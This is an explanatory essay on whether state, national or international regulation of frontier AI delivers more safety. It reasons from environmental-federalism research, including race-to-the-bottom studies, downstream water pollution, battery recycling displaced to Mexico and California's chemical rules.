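# Does the level of government that regulates AI change how much safety it delivers?

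## How the level of a rule could change the safety it delivers

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Laws often identify them by the computing power used to train them. California has a law on frontier AI and the European Union has the AI Act, while the US federal government and several international bodies also want a role. A company that offers one model worldwide can therefore face rule-makers at the state, national, regional (EU) and international levels. The question is whether the same rule would prevent more or less harm if a different level of government wrote or enforced it.

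People who compare a Californian rule with a federal one usually compare several things at once: which level writes the rule, which level enforces it, and how strict it is. Each can vary without the others, as American pollution law shows. In 1970 Congress directed the federal Environmental Protection Agency to set air quality standards for the whole country, but two years later it directed the states to set their own standards for water. The economist Wallace Oates, who founded much of the theory in this field, saw no clear reason for the difference. In *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism* (2001), he adds that central governments commonly write environmental standards and leave states or provinces to carry them out. A strict rule written by a central government can therefore be left to a supervisor, the authority that examines firms and enforces the rule, that is too small to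 examine any of them.

### Counting what a rule prevents

A simple account keeps these things separate. The safety a rule delivers is the net reduction in harm it causes:

safety delivered = (harm covered × share removed if firms obey × compliance rate) − displaced harm + voluntary spread

Displaced harm is harm that moves to a place or firm the rule does not cover. This often happens through regulatory arbitrage, in which a firm chooses where or how to do something so that a weaker rule or supervisor applies. Voluntary spread is protection that firms extend to people outside the rule's territory without being legally required to.

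The figures below are invented and serve only to show the arithmetic. Total harm is 100 units.

| Rule | Harm covered | Cut if obeyed | Compliance | Displaced | Spread | Safety delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict state rule | 60 | 50% | 80% | 10 | 5 | 19 |
| Weak national rule | 95 | 20% | 90% | 0 | 0 | 17.1 |
| Strict national rule | 95 | 50% | 80% | 0 | 0 | 38 |

The strict state rule removes 24 units of harm at home, loses 10 to displacement and gains 5 from voluntary spread, for a net reduction of 19. It narrowly beats the weak national rule, but the order would flip if displacement rose from 10 to 12 units or if the national rule cut harm by 23% instead of 20%. We can learn little about the effect of level from either result, because the two rules also differ in strictness and compliance. The bottom row holds both fixed by moving the state's own rule to the national level,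 which doubles the net reduction from 19 to 38. Wider coverage adds 14 units and the end of displacement adds 10, while the 5 units from voluntary spread are lost.

A national legislature might never pass the strict version of a rule. The level of government can affect safety directly, through what the rule covers, whether activity moves out of its reach, and whether the rule spreads to other places. It can also affect safety indirectly, through how strict a rule is politically possible at each level and how well that level enforces it. Most disputes in the literature are about the indirect effects.

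A higher-level rule does not always eliminate displacement, although the table assumes for simplicity that it does. In *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (1997), Revesz, a law professor at New York University, describes how smokestacks grew taller after the 1970 air law. The federal standards limited the concentration of pollutants in the air of each area, so a state could meet them by having its plants build taller stacks, which carried the pollution to states downwind. The number of stacks higher than 500 feet rose from two in 1970 to more than 180 by 1985. Later regulations on stack height reduced the problem.

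### Harm that lands somewhere else

A spillover is harm or benefit that falls outside the jurisdiction deciding on a rule. Suppose a rule costs 6 and averts harm of 10, for a net gain of 4. A state government that answers only to its own residents weighs the full cost against only the harm they would have suffered. If 70% of the harm would fall on its residents, the state counts a benefit of 7 and adopts the rule. If only half would, it counts a benefit of 5 and rejects the rule, so everyone together loses the net gain of 4. The break-even share is 60%, which is the cost divided by the total benefit. For a rule that costs 2 and averts the same harm, the break-even share is 20%, so as the state's share of the harm falls, it rejects expensive rules first.

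People outside a state can also bear some of the costs of its rules. *Environmental Federalism*, in the magazine Resources, traces most arguments against local control to the principle that a region decides badly when others bear some of the costs or benefits of its policy. For example, if a rule costs 12 and prevents 10 in harm, but a third of the cost and half of the benefit fall within the state, the state weighs 4 against 5 and adopts a rule that leaves the world worse off. A state whose technology firms earn most of their money elsewhere could be in this position.

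Oates sorts pollutants by how far their effects travel, and his three cases carry over to other harms. In the first, environmental quality everywhere depends on total emissions, which makes it a pure public good. Oates's examples are carbon dioxide and the chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, and no locality can protect itself from these on its own. In the second, quality depends only on local emissions, as is roughly true of drinking water and refuse. Most pollution belongs to the third case, which lies between the other two, and harms both the place that emits it and some of its neighbors.

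The harms from frontier AI probably range from global to local. If someone used a model to build a biological weapon, the harm could occur anywhere, regardless of where the developer trained the model. If that harm fell evenly on the world's population, California would bear about 0.5% of it, the United States about 4% and the EU between 5 and 6%. By the threshold reasoning, even a national government would then underinvest in prevention unless the rule were very cheap or the harm very large, and both may be true of some proposed AI rules. By contrast, if a state agency used a faulty AI system to screen benefit claims, nearly all the victims would live in that state.

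Economists have long held that local governments provide too little of goods whose benefits spill over into other jurisdictions. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024), a review of this literature, still treats that as the general rule. It describes exceptions, chiefly models in which communities pay one another or compete for polluting capital in a way that happens to cancel the problem, but judges them idiosyncratic. In the textbook remedy, the lower level of government still makes the decision, but the central government pays part of the cost, and a larger part where spillovers are larger. In the example where half the harm falls within the state, a grant of slightly more than 1 would lead the state to adopt the rule.

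Neighboring governments might also bargain over pollution. Oates thinks this is easier when each harms the other, since each can offer to cut its own pollution in return. When harm flows one way, as along a river, somebody has to pay the upstream party to pollute less. Revesz doubts that American states could reach such bargains over air pollution. They have no agreed baseline for who may pollute whom and no accepted method for tracing a plant's emissions to distant air, and the set of affected states changes with every source.

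### The case for deciding locally

Spillovers are the main argument for moving a rule to a higher level of government. The main argument for keeping it at a lower level is the decentralization theorem, which Oates published in 1972. Under the theorem, letting each jurisdiction choose how much of a public good to provide is at least as efficient as imposing any single amount on all of them, provided that the benefits stay inside each jurisdiction and local governments can supply the good as cheaply as the central government can. Lipatov and Weichenrieder (2016), in *A Decentralization Theorem of Taxation*, reduce these conditions to no spillovers and no economies of scale. For example, if people in one state want harm cut by 30% and people in another want it cut by 70%, a uniform 50% cut suits neither. If both want 50%, local choice produces the same result as a uniform rule.

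Oates also assumed that a central government supplies the same amount of a public good everywhere. Bloch and Zenginobuz (2011), in *Oates' Decentralization Theorem with Household Mobility*, follow earlier economists in dropping this assumption, which they consider unrealistic. In their model, two jurisdictions each provide a public good, and residents benefit from their own jurisdiction's supply plus some fraction of the neighbor's. A legislature that decides for both may give them different amounts. Local provision is better only when that fraction is not too high and few people can move between the jurisdictions, because mobility makes the two compete and drives provision down. Revesz defends something close to Oates's assumption on practical grounds. A central regulator could in principle tailor its rules to every region, but it would need an enormous amount of information, and federal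 rules in the United States have mostly been uniform.

The theorem concerns welfare, meaning benefits minus costs, rather than safety. A state whose residents prefer jobs to cleaner air will choose a lax rule, which is efficient under the theorem but delivers less safety. An economist's conclusion that local control is "better" may therefore be compatible with more harm.

### Do states race each other to the bottom?

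Even where every condition of the theorem holds, competition between states might spoil the result. In a race to the bottom, jurisdictions weaken their rules or enforcement in response to one another, to attract or keep business. (In a race to the top, they tighten their rules in response to one another.) One state relaxes a standard to draw a factory from its neighbor, and the neighbor relaxes its own to win the factory back. The factories may end up where they started, with both states more polluted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move leaves both worse off. Because a race to the bottom can happen even if no pollution crosses a border, a pervasive one would justify national minimum standards for every firm that can move, whereas a spillover calls for a targeted limit on the pollution that crosses the border.

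American lawyers long took for granted that a race to the bottom justified federal environmental law. Revesz attacked this view in 1992 in the *New York University Law Review*, and the 1997 article restates his argument. He argues that states competing for industry are selling the right to locate in their territory, and that competition among sellers is normally healthy. He draws on the leading economic model of such competition, which Oates and Robert Schwab published in 1988. In the model, each jurisdiction sets a tax on capital and an environmental standard. More capital brings residents higher wages, but also dirtier air or lower tax revenue. Competition pushes the net tax to zero, so that firms pay exactly for the public services they use. Each jurisdiction then tightens its standard to the socially optimal point, where residents' willingness to pay for slightly cleaner air equals the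 wages they would give up for it.

The model depends on strong assumptions: many small jurisdictions, no strategic behavior toward neighbors, and a full set of taxes. Oates concedes that the result can fail without them. If a local government can tax only mobile capital, for instance, each firm brings in more revenue than it costs to serve, so the government has a reason to use lax standards to attract firms. Revesz accepts that strategic interaction can make rules too weak, as when a firm with market power extracts a lax standard. But he replies that it can equally make them too strict, as when a state with market power imposes a harsh one. Minimum standards would then be the wrong remedy about as often as the right one. Revesz also argues that if a federal standard barred states from competing on pollution, they would compete on worker protection or taxes instead, and that nothing short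 of federalizing everything would stop them.

Kirsten Engel replied in 1997 with a survey of the people who set state environmental standards. According to Revesz, nearly a third of the regulators said their state had altered a standard because another state's was less stringent, and somewhat fewer said it had responded to a more stringent one. A substantial minority of states relaxed standards to attract industry. Engel combined this with studies that found environmental rules have little influence on where firms locate. If so, states that relax their standards give up clean air and attract almost no extra industry.

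Revesz answered that sellers adjust their prices in healthy markets too, and that a small influence on location is still an influence. He also suggested that the relaxed standards might have been too strict to begin with, but offers no evidence that this was usually the case. This point matters less for safety than for welfare, because a relaxed standard prevents less harm whether or not the old one was worth its cost. Engel's survey records what officials said about their motives and cannot show how much protection was lost. Oates, reviewing the theoretical literature in 2001, called it inconclusive and thought the real issue was the size of the distortion. A race to the bottom might exist but lower standards only slightly. The realistic alternative to distorted local rules is a uniform national rule, which has inefficiencies of its own.

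Frontier AI does not fit the competitive model well in any case. A handful of companies build the leading models, and several of the most important are based in California. Both the companies and the state have market power, so by Revesz's account the outcome could go either way.

Politics might differ between levels even without a race. Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, lists among the usual reasons for federal rules that the national political process may protect the environment better, a view that was especially persuasive around 1970, when many thought the states had failed. Daniel Esty, another of Revesz's critics, argued that environmental groups reach critical mass more easily at the national level. Revesz sees the opposite risk: a national group must hold together members with different local priorities, while a company that operates nationwide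 loses nothing by lobbying in one capital. Neither side had much evidence beyond plausible reasoning. Economies of scale are a stronger reason to centralize one task, assessing how dangerous something is. Even Revesz, who is generally skeptical of centralization, sees little reason for every state to repeat that work. Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities looks like work of this kind.

### How a strict rule travels

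Races and spillovers make lower-level rules look weak, but voluntary spread works in their favor. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the tendency of businesses to follow EU rules in places with laxer laws the "Brussels effect." *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) sets out the theory's five conditions. The EU market must be large enough that firms want to be in it. The EU must have the regulatory capacity to design and impose its requirements. Those requirements must be strict enough that a firm meeting them will probably satisfy other jurisdictions as well. The target must be inelastic, meaning that regulation does not much change demand for the product. Finally, the product must be non-divisible, because a firm that can cheaply sell one version in Europe and another elsewhere will do so.

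How easily a developer can offer different versions of an AI product in different places depends largely on engineering cost. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a separate version may require the developer to change a fundamental feature early and then maintain two sets of technology in parallel. When a rule requires such a change, offering one compliant version worldwide may be cheaper. By that logic, a duty to test a frontier model before release should also benefit people outside the jurisdiction that imposes it, because the developer trains the model once and the test results hold everywhere. Developers can more easily limit other measures, such as refusing certain user requests or labeling generated images, to the countries that require them.

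The Brussels effect is de facto when firms apply an EU rule abroad although no law there requires it, and de jure when governments abroad copy the rule into their own laws. The two can reinforce each other, since a company that already complies everywhere has reason to lobby for its rivals to face the same burden. The same process can start from a large American state, in which case it is called the California effect. Almada doubts that the conditions for the effect hold well for the AI Act, partly because firms may find it easier to fight the rules or sell separate versions of their products than to comply everywhere.

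### Floors, ceilings and weakest links

When a higher level of government legislates, it must also decide which lower-level laws to displace. Lawyers call this displacement preemption. A rule that sets a floor preempts only weaker rules, so lower levels may go further, while a ceiling preempts stricter ones. Revesz notes that most federal environmental standards in the United States are floors, though some rules for pesticides and vehicles are both floors and ceilings.

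In the invented example, if the weak national rule passes as a ceiling, it overrides the strict state rule, and safety delivered is 17.1. If it passes as a floor, which could require changing only a single clause on state law, the state rule stays in force. The state rule then removes 24 units from the harm it covers, and the national rule removes 6.3 from the remaining 35. With displacement and spread unchanged, the total is 25.3, or a little less if some of the voluntary spread reaches harm that the national rule already removes.

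A serious argument for ceilings is that, where production has large economies of scale, fifty different product standards would break up a national market and raise costs for everyone. Revesz finds this convincing for product standards but much less so for rules about how factories make products, since goods from differently regulated factories can still trade in one market. The distinction is less clear for AI, because a requirement on how a developer trains or secures a model governs a process but can also shape the one product that the developer sells everywhere.

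How much a gap in coverage matters depends on how separate efforts combine. Suppose three jurisdictions provide protection of 90, 90 and 20. Cuts in carbon dioxide or ozone-depleting chemicals add up, so every unit counts wherever it comes from. For a weakest-link good, such as a sea wall around an island that several villages share, only the lowest effort counts. Everyone is protected at 20, and raising one of the 90s to 100 achieves nothing. For a best-shot good, such as a vaccine that one laboratory can develop for the world, only the highest effort counts. Protection is already at 90, and the third jurisdiction's low effort hardly matters, except in deciding who pays.

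Different parts of AI safety seem to be different kinds of public good. A better method for detecting deception in a model is a best-shot good, and a single rich jurisdiction can fund it. Preventing the public release of a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) is close to a weakest-link problem, because once a developer anywhere publishes them, people can copy and run the model even in countries that forbid its release. A very strict rule in one state therefore does little to prevent the model's spread, and a modest rule with worldwide reach could do more.

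### Which cases can separate level from strictness

Theory leaves so much open that the answer has to come from cases, and many that look relevant don't help. Comparing a tough state with a lenient country, as the first two rows of the table do, mixes the effect of level with that of strictness. The informative cases are those in which the level changes while the firms or the rules stay the same. For example, a bank may answer to a state examiner and then to a federal one under the same rulebook, or lenders may carry on the same business after a federal agency lifts a state's limits. That kind of preemption changes strictness along with level, so it shows only their combined effect, but at least the firms and the place stay the same. If a company redesigns a product for every market after one jurisdiction acts, the case shows how far a rule's effects can spread. In every case, someone must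 also have measured harm or conduct, because the text of a law shows only what firms were supposed to do.

A simple before-and-after comparison can also mislead, because it would attribute all the improvement after 1970 to the federal air law passed that year. Oates, using data that Indur Goklany assembled, reports that national emissions of particulates had been falling since the late 1940s, and that 82 local air pollution programs were running by 1956. Emissions of carbon monoxide and nitrogen dioxide, by contrast, grew until 1970 and fell afterward. The move to federal regulation therefore looks decisive for those two gases but nearly irrelevant for particulates.

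## Polluting industry: American states and the move of battery recycling to Mexico

American pollution law allows something close to a controlled comparison, because the standards are federal but the enforcer is sometimes a federal agency and sometimes a state. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national standards under the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and the main hazardous waste law. A state can apply to run a program itself. If its program is at least as strict as the federal standards, the EPA authorizes the state to issue permits, inspect plants and punish violations. Elsewhere the EPA's regional offices do that work. By 2000, more than 80% of states had full or partial approval under each of the three laws, according to *Environmental Federalism Part I* (Organ, 2000).

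Authorized states have a lot of freedom. Sigman (2005), in *Transboundary spillovers and decentralization of environmental policies*, cites federal auditors who found that permit limits for sewage works of similar size differed by several orders of magnitude. The EPA can in principle take back a state's program, but when Arkansas refused to impose federal discharge limits on municipal sewage, the agency's regional office called doing so unrealistic.

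### Do states follow their lenient rivals?

If states race to the bottom, an authorized state should go easier on its factories when competing states do. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, looked for this pattern in state enforcement of the air, water and hazardous waste laws from 1985 to 2000. The data record how many inspections each state made per regulated facility in a year, and how many enforcement actions it took, from warning notices to fines. The basic model is:

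state's enforcement rate = δ × competitors' average rate + state characteristics + fixed effects for state and year

If δ is above zero, a state's enforcement rises and falls with its competitors'. A state's competitors are the other states in its economic region, with larger states counting for more. Because states may respond to one another within the same year, a simple regression could not separate cause from effect. Konisky therefore predicts the competitors' enforcement rate from their income, population and urbanization, and uses the prediction instead of the actual rate.

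A positive δ does not establish a race to the bottom, because states could also be following one another upward. The theory predicts that states stricter than their competitors will relax, while more lenient states will stay where they are. Konisky found that states clearly respond to their competitors, but they moved toward their competitors' level of strictness both when this would help them attract business and when it would hurt.

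Perhaps only vulnerable states join a race to the bottom. In *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (2007), Konisky tested whether states follow their competitors more closely when their economies are small, slow-growing or heavily polluting, or when their industries can easily move. Only small size made a difference, and the evidence for that was modest. The paper also describes an earlier test by Arik Levinson that is more directly relevant to the level of government. The Reagan administration gave states more control over environmental policy in the 1980s, which should have intensified any race to the bottom, but Levinson found no convincing evidence that it did.

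Other results point toward a race to the bottom. Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, studied how states enforce the federal law on surface mining. States adjusted their enforcement only when they were stricter than their competitors. More recently, Konisky and Woods, in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, examined 35 years of state enforcement of the mining and air pollution laws and found the same pattern in both. For air pollution, this overturns Konisky's earlier result, which covered a period less than half as long. The new study does not cover water or hazardous waste, so the earlier finding still stands for those.

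In mining, Konisky and Woods found a stronger race to the bottom among states during Republican presidencies, possibly because states have more room to relax enforcement when federal oversight is loose. That oversight does change with the administration. In February 2026, for example, the federal mining office repealed a 2024 change to its "ten-day notices" (Harvard EELP, *OSMRE Finalized Rule Reverting Ten-Day Notice Process to 2020 Framework*, 2026). The office uses these notices to alert a state to a suspected violation and give it ten days to respond.

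Many states have also barred their own environmental agencies from regulating emissions more strictly than federal law requires. In those states, nearly all the protection depends on how strict the federal standard is. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, traces the spread of these laws to economic competition between states.

### Rivers below the state line

Enforcement counts show how active regulators are, but not how much pollution they prevent. Sigman measured pollution using records from 501 river monitoring stations between 1973 and 1995, combining five common measures of water quality, including oxygen, fecal bacteria and phosphorus, into an index. The EPA authorized states to take over enforcement in different years, so Sigman could compare the same stretch of river before and after its state took over. The national standards stayed in place throughout.

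Water quality hardly changed within the state that took over. The estimate is a 0.7% improvement, with a margin of error from about 2% worse to almost 4% better. In the next state downstream, water quality was 4% lower when the upstream state ran its own program. Along rivers that form a state border, it was about 6% lower if at least one of the two states was authorized. When Sigman counted only stations within 50 miles of a border as upstream or downstream, the 6% result disappeared but the 4% result remained. The 4% result fell to 2% and lost statistical significance when Sigman used annual averages instead of summer ones, so the downstream effect is probably real but not firmly established.

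Damage that appears only downstream looks like free-riding, in which a state saves on pollution control because its neighbors bear the harm. If states had weakened enforcement to compete for business, in a race to the bottom, their own rivers should have become dirtier too. The Clean Water Act's national standards, which are better suited to preventing such a race, did not prevent the downstream damage. Sigman suggests federal fees or subsidies that reflect the harm to other states, while leaving the states in charge of enforcement.

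Sigman put the environmental cost to downstream households at $17 million in 1983. Another study valued the total benefits of the Clean Water Act at $11 billion a year, so the cost of free-riding was well under 1% of the law's benefits. The $17 million excludes any extra cleanup spending by downstream states, but returning enforcement to the EPA would still have gained little, at least for these common pollutants. The problem could be larger between countries, which have no federal standard above them. *International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers* (Sigman, 2002) found signs that free-riding substantially increases pollution in international rivers, but the estimates were sensitive to how the model handled differences between countries.

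### Plants near the downwind border

A state can also export air pollution by choosing where plants go. *Gone with the Wind* (Monogan, Konisky and Woods, 2017) compared the locations of major air polluters with those of large hazardous waste generators. Both need similar sites, but the wind cannot carry hazardous waste into the next state. According to the American Journal of Political Science's summary of the paper (2016), the odds that a facility is an air polluter rather than a waste generator are 22.4% lower at the site farthest upwind than at the state's downwind border. The effect is stronger for plants with highly toxic emissions.

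The pattern is weaker in states with stronger environmental programs and more pronounced in states that use more incentives to recruit heavy industry. Competition for business and free-riding can therefore occur together, when a state attracts a factory and people in the neighboring state breathe much of the smoke. The Clean Air Act has provisions against interstate pollution, but Monogan and his coauthors say they have historically been ineffective.

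*Downwind and Out* (Morehouse and Rubin, 2026) found similar behavior in the siting of American power plants. Decision-makers disproportionately placed coal plants where less of the pollution would blow across their own county or state. They did not do this with gas plants, which pollute less, so it is less likely that border sites simply suit power plants for other reasons. An earlier version of the paper estimated that 50 to 75% of emissions leave the state of origin within 12 hours. These siting studies show who bears the harm, but they do not measure how much total harm would fall if a federal agency chose the sites.

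### Lead crosses a national border

In January 2009 the EPA tightened the national limit on lead in outdoor air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic meter, while Mexico's limit stayed at 1.5. The new limit mainly affected plants that recycle car batteries for their lead, which is especially dangerous to fetuses and young children. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2022) studied the effects in both countries in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*.

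The rule reduced airborne lead in the United States. Tanaka and colleagues compared air monitors near plants that exceeded the new limit with monitors near lead-emitting plants that already met it. Relative to the second group, lead near the affected plants fell by 0.242 micrograms from an average of 0.549, a drop of 44%. Some of the decline probably came from cleaner equipment, but some of the work also left the country. American lead output from battery recycling fell by 13% between 2007 and 2014, and only 10 of the 15 plants that operated in 2007 were still running at the end of 2014.

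Exports of used batteries to Mexico were roughly flat from 2005 to 2008, then quadrupled between January 2009 and the end of 2014. In an online appendix, Tanaka and colleagues searched for a break in the export trend without fixing its date in advance, and found one between May and August 2009. Exports of other metal products did not rise in the same way. In Mexico, value added at battery recyclers grew by 243% between 2008 and 2013, up from 62% over the previous five years. In similar metal industries, growth fell from 78% to slightly below zero over the same periods.

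Tanaka and colleagues measured the effect on health by comparing births to mothers living within two miles of a Mexican recycling plant with births to mothers living two to four miles away, before and after 2009. Their preferred estimate compares women who gave birth in the same hospital in the same year, so differences between hospitals cannot explain the result. In Ministry of Health hospitals, which mostly serve poorer families, the share of babies weighing under 2.5 kilograms rose by 4.8 percentage points near the plants relative to the area farther away, or about one extra underweight baby in every 21 births. The share before 2009 was 12.8%. Average birthweight fell by 38.5 grams. Across all hospitals, the share of underweight babies rose by 2 percentage points from a base of 9.5%, with no significant effect in private or other public hospitals.

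Nobody systematically measured airborne lead outside Mexico City, so Tanaka and colleagues had to infer exposure from the growth of the industry. The timing is also slightly odd, because the harm appeared in 2009 and then stayed level or declined a little, even though battery exports kept growing for years. They suggest that public pressure on the plants may explain part of the decline. The effect is also large compared with most earlier estimates. A study of industrial plant openings in the United States found an increase of only 0.2 percentage points within a mile. But lead recyclers are unusually dirty, and it is hard to think of another cause that would start in 2009 and affect only the neighborhoods closest to these plants.

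It is unknown whether the American rule reduced harm overall, because the study did not measure health gains near the American plants. Earlier research suggests that the benefit to American births was small, but it did not focus on people living near battery recyclers, who are often poor. Lead also damages children's learning, so fewer underweight births would be only part of the benefit. Still, American air monitors alone would make the rule look better than it was, because they do not measure pollution in Mexico.

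Most earlier research found little movement of dirty industry from rich countries to poor ones. In 2020 the World Bank wrote that strict environmental rules had not caused large relocations. One of the better studies, by Rema Hanna, found that amendments to the Clean Air Act led American companies to invest more abroad, but not disproportionately in developing countries. Battery recycling may be unusual. Industries with high pollution-control costs often have plants that are hard to move, whereas used batteries and recovered lead are both fairly easy to ship. The case shows that displacement can do serious harm, but not how often it does.

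### What a North American rule would have changed

If a shared limit had also held Mexican plants to 0.15 micrograms, recyclers could not have avoided the cost of pollution controls by sending batteries south. That cost was an estimated $9.6 million a year for 14 American plants, or about $690,000 per plant. Some recycling might still have moved to Mexico for cheaper labor, but the plants there would have released less lead.

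The batteries could also be legally exported to few other countries. The Basel Convention, an international treaty on hazardous waste, in principle bars its 188 members from trading such waste with non-members unless they have a separate agreement. The United States never ratified the treaty, and its only agreements covering exports were with Canada and Mexico. A rule for the United States, Canada and Mexico would therefore have covered nearly every legal destination.

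A shared limit would have needed someone to check compliance, though. The American standard depends on monitors near the plants, which Mexico mostly lacked. A requirement for particular equipment inside each plant would have been easier to check. Mexico introduced its own rule on emissions from lead recycling plants in January 2015. The three governments would also have had to agree on the limit. If they had chosen a uniform limit of 0.5, Mexican families would have gained protection while some Americans lost it. A shared minimum standard that each country could exceed would have avoided that problem, but some of the incentive to export would have remained.

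The United States could also have acted alone by allowing battery exports only to plants that met the American limit. That would have addressed the displacement without a new level of government, if someone could inspect the plants in Mexico.

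## Chemical rules from California and the EU that changed products elsewhere

A battery recycler can escape a strict rule by moving its plant, but a company that sells in California has to meet California's product rules wherever it manufactures. Rules on products should therefore spread more easily than rules on factories. Chemicals are unusually good for testing this because researchers can measure them in house dust, blood and urine, inside and outside the jurisdiction that made the rule.

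### A warning label that companies try to avoid

California voters passed Proposition 65 in 1986 by almost two to one. It requires the state to keep a list of chemicals that cause cancer, birth defects or other reproductive harm. The list had 879 entries in August 2026, according to *Establishing Proposition 65 Safe Harbor Levels for Estragole and Methyleugenol in Cosmetics*. Most chemicals are listed because another expert body found them harmful, but the state's own scientific committees can also add them. Polsky and Schwarzman (2020), in *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law*, count 111 listings in which California identified a harm that no other authority had recognized at the time.

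Starting a year after a chemical is listed, the law requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to it, for example with a label or a sign. Apart from a limit on discharges into drinking water, it does not restrict the chemical's use. The duty to warn applies only above a threshold. For a carcinogen, this is the dose that would cause one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people over a lifetime of exposure. For a chemical that harms reproduction, it is a thousandth of the dose at which researchers observe no effect. A company can therefore avoid the label by reducing the chemical to below the threshold.

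Under Proposition 65, anyone who gives 60 days' notice can sue a business for failing to warn, if no public prosecutor has taken up the case. Penalties can reach $2,500 per violation. A private plaintiff keeps a quarter and can recover legal fees. Private suits number in the thousands and public ones only in the hundreds, so enforcement depends little on the state's budget. *Proposition 65 in 2026* (2026), an overview by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, counts more than 2,600 private notices of violation in roughly the first half of the year.

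Settlements that earn plaintiffs money do not always reduce anyone's exposure. The California Assembly's *AB 2577* (2026), an analysis of a bill to tighten court approval of settlements, describes a 2024 settlement with Bumble Bee Foods that allowed mercury exposure to rise without any warning to consumers. The court approved it over the attorney general's objection.

The labels seem to influence companies more than shoppers. California updated its warning signs about alcohol in 2018, but *Awareness of Alcohol and Cancer Risk and the California Proposition 65* found no evidence that the update made Californians more aware of the cancer risk, relative to people in other states. But companies hate to tell customers that a product contains a carcinogen, according to 32 interviews with managers at large manufacturers and retailers, summarized in Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching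 out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025). In 78% of the interviews, the manager said Proposition 65 had led businesses to reformulate products. Of the manufacturers, 63% said it had also led them to reformulate products they sold outside California.

Companies need the label only on goods sold in California, so in principle they could keep the old formula elsewhere. Environmental Health News' *Stricter toxic chemical rules reduce Californians’ exposures* explains that separate versions for different states are difficult to make and sell. Buyers add to the pressure to reformulate. Some hospitals, for example, ask their suppliers to use Green Seal, a certifier that allows no Proposition 65 chemicals in cleaning products. However, the interviews cover a small sample of companies describing their own conduct, and the 63% of manufacturers amounts to at most 20 firms.

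Factories are different, because a company can clean up one plant and leave its others alone. Polsky and Schwarzman describe a comparison by the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, which found that industrial releases of listed chemicals fell considerably more in California than in the country as a whole during the law's first decade. The law evidently reduced pollution in California, but most of that benefit did not extend to other states.

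### Chemical levels in Californians and other Americans

If companies reformulated for the whole country, exposure should have fallen everywhere. Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States*, looked for this in a federal health survey that examines about 5,000 people a year and tests many of them for chemicals. They studied 37 chemicals between 1999 and 2016. Eleven of these joined the Proposition 65 list during that period, so Knox and colleagues could compare levels before and after. Their model was, in outline:

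log of concentration = a × listed + b × Californian + c × (listed and Californian) + personal characteristics

The coefficient a measures the change after listing for people outside California, and c measures how much that change differed for Californians. Levels of six of the 11 chemicals declined after listing. The change in average levels did not differ significantly between Californians and people elsewhere for any of the 11.

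Bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in some plastics and can linings, is typical. Its coefficients imply that outside California, average levels in the years after the listing were about 39% lower than in the whole period before it. Inside California they were 33% lower, and the gap between the two figures is well within the margin of error. Between 2013–14 and 2015–16 alone, the national median fell by 15%.

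We would expect equal declines if California's law had changed products nationwide, but also if it had done nothing and national pressures had reduced exposure everywhere. Of the 15 chemicals in the study that California had not listed by 2016, 11 also declined. During the same years, other states, Congress and foreign governments were restricting phthalates, a family of plastic softeners that were also the target of consumer campaigns.

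The timing of the BPA listing also fits poorly with the decline. California listed BPA in 2013, removed it after a court case and listed it again in 2015. Companies have a year to comply, so the duty to warn began only in 2016, the year the data end. The listing can explain the decline only if companies acted before the duty took effect.

Better evidence comes from pairs of similar chemicals. As BPA fell by 15%, the median level of bisphenol S (BPS), an unlisted chemical that can replace it, rose by 20%. One phthalate declined after California listed it in 2005, while levels of an unlisted relative rose by 240% between 2001–02 and 2015–16. Another phthalate, DiNP, became more common after California listed the chemical it often replaced. California then listed DiNP in 2013, and its median level in Americans fell by 65% over the next two years. This pattern suggests that companies across the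 country were responding to a list of particular chemicals, although California's was not the only such list. A general decline in chemical exposure would not produce the same pattern.

Replacement is a form of displacement in which the harm moves to another chemical instead of another place. The 15% drop in BPA therefore overstates the gain in safety, perhaps by a lot if BPS is about as harmful. California has been slow to act on BPS. Companies became liable for penalties over it only at the end of 2024, but it accounted for nearly a fifth of all notices in 2025, according to Greenberg Traurig. The state is now considering listing a broader class of bisphenols at once.

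California's direct limits on diesel engines, by contrast, mostly benefited Californians, because a truck's exhaust stays near the road. The limits cut the state's diesel emissions by 78% between 1990 and 2014. Knox and colleagues found that levels of several diesel-related chemicals were roughly a fifth to a third lower in Californians than in other Americans.

Federal courts can weaken the effect of California's Proposition 65 warnings in every state. LexBlog reports that one court permanently barred the warnings about acrylamide in food because the state may not compel companies to repeat a disputed scientific claim. California appealed. In June 2026, the state's attorney general conceded that cancer warnings about diethanolamine, an ingredient in some cosmetics, also violate the First Amendment. If companies no longer fear having to carry a warning, they have less reason to reformulate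 their products, whether they sell them in California or elsewhere.

### A fire test that filled sofas with flame retardants

Market power can spread harmful rules as well as protective ones. In the mid-1970s, California introduced Technical Bulletin 117 (TB 117), a flammability standard that required the foam in furniture to withstand a small open flame for 12 seconds. TB 117 did not mention any chemical, but manufacturers usually met it by adding flame retardants.

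The main flame retardant in furniture foam until 2004 was pentaBDE, a mixture of chemicals called PBDEs. Companies used about 46,000 metric tons of it in the United States and Canada between 1970 and 2004, mainly in furniture, according to *Hand-Me-Down Hazard*. In one couch more than 20 years old, it still made up about 4% of the foam's weight. PBDEs are not chemically bound to foam, so they escape into house dust, which people swallow. Small children swallow the most because they play on the floor and put their hands in their mouths.

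Furniture makers used the retardants well beyond California. Heather Stapleton, a chemist at Duke University, and colleagues tested foam from 102 American couches bought between 1985 and 2010 and found flame retardants in 85% of them. *Racial/ethnic and geographic differences in polybrominated diphenyl ether (PBDE) levels* reports that North Americans typically have the highest levels of pentaBDE in the world.

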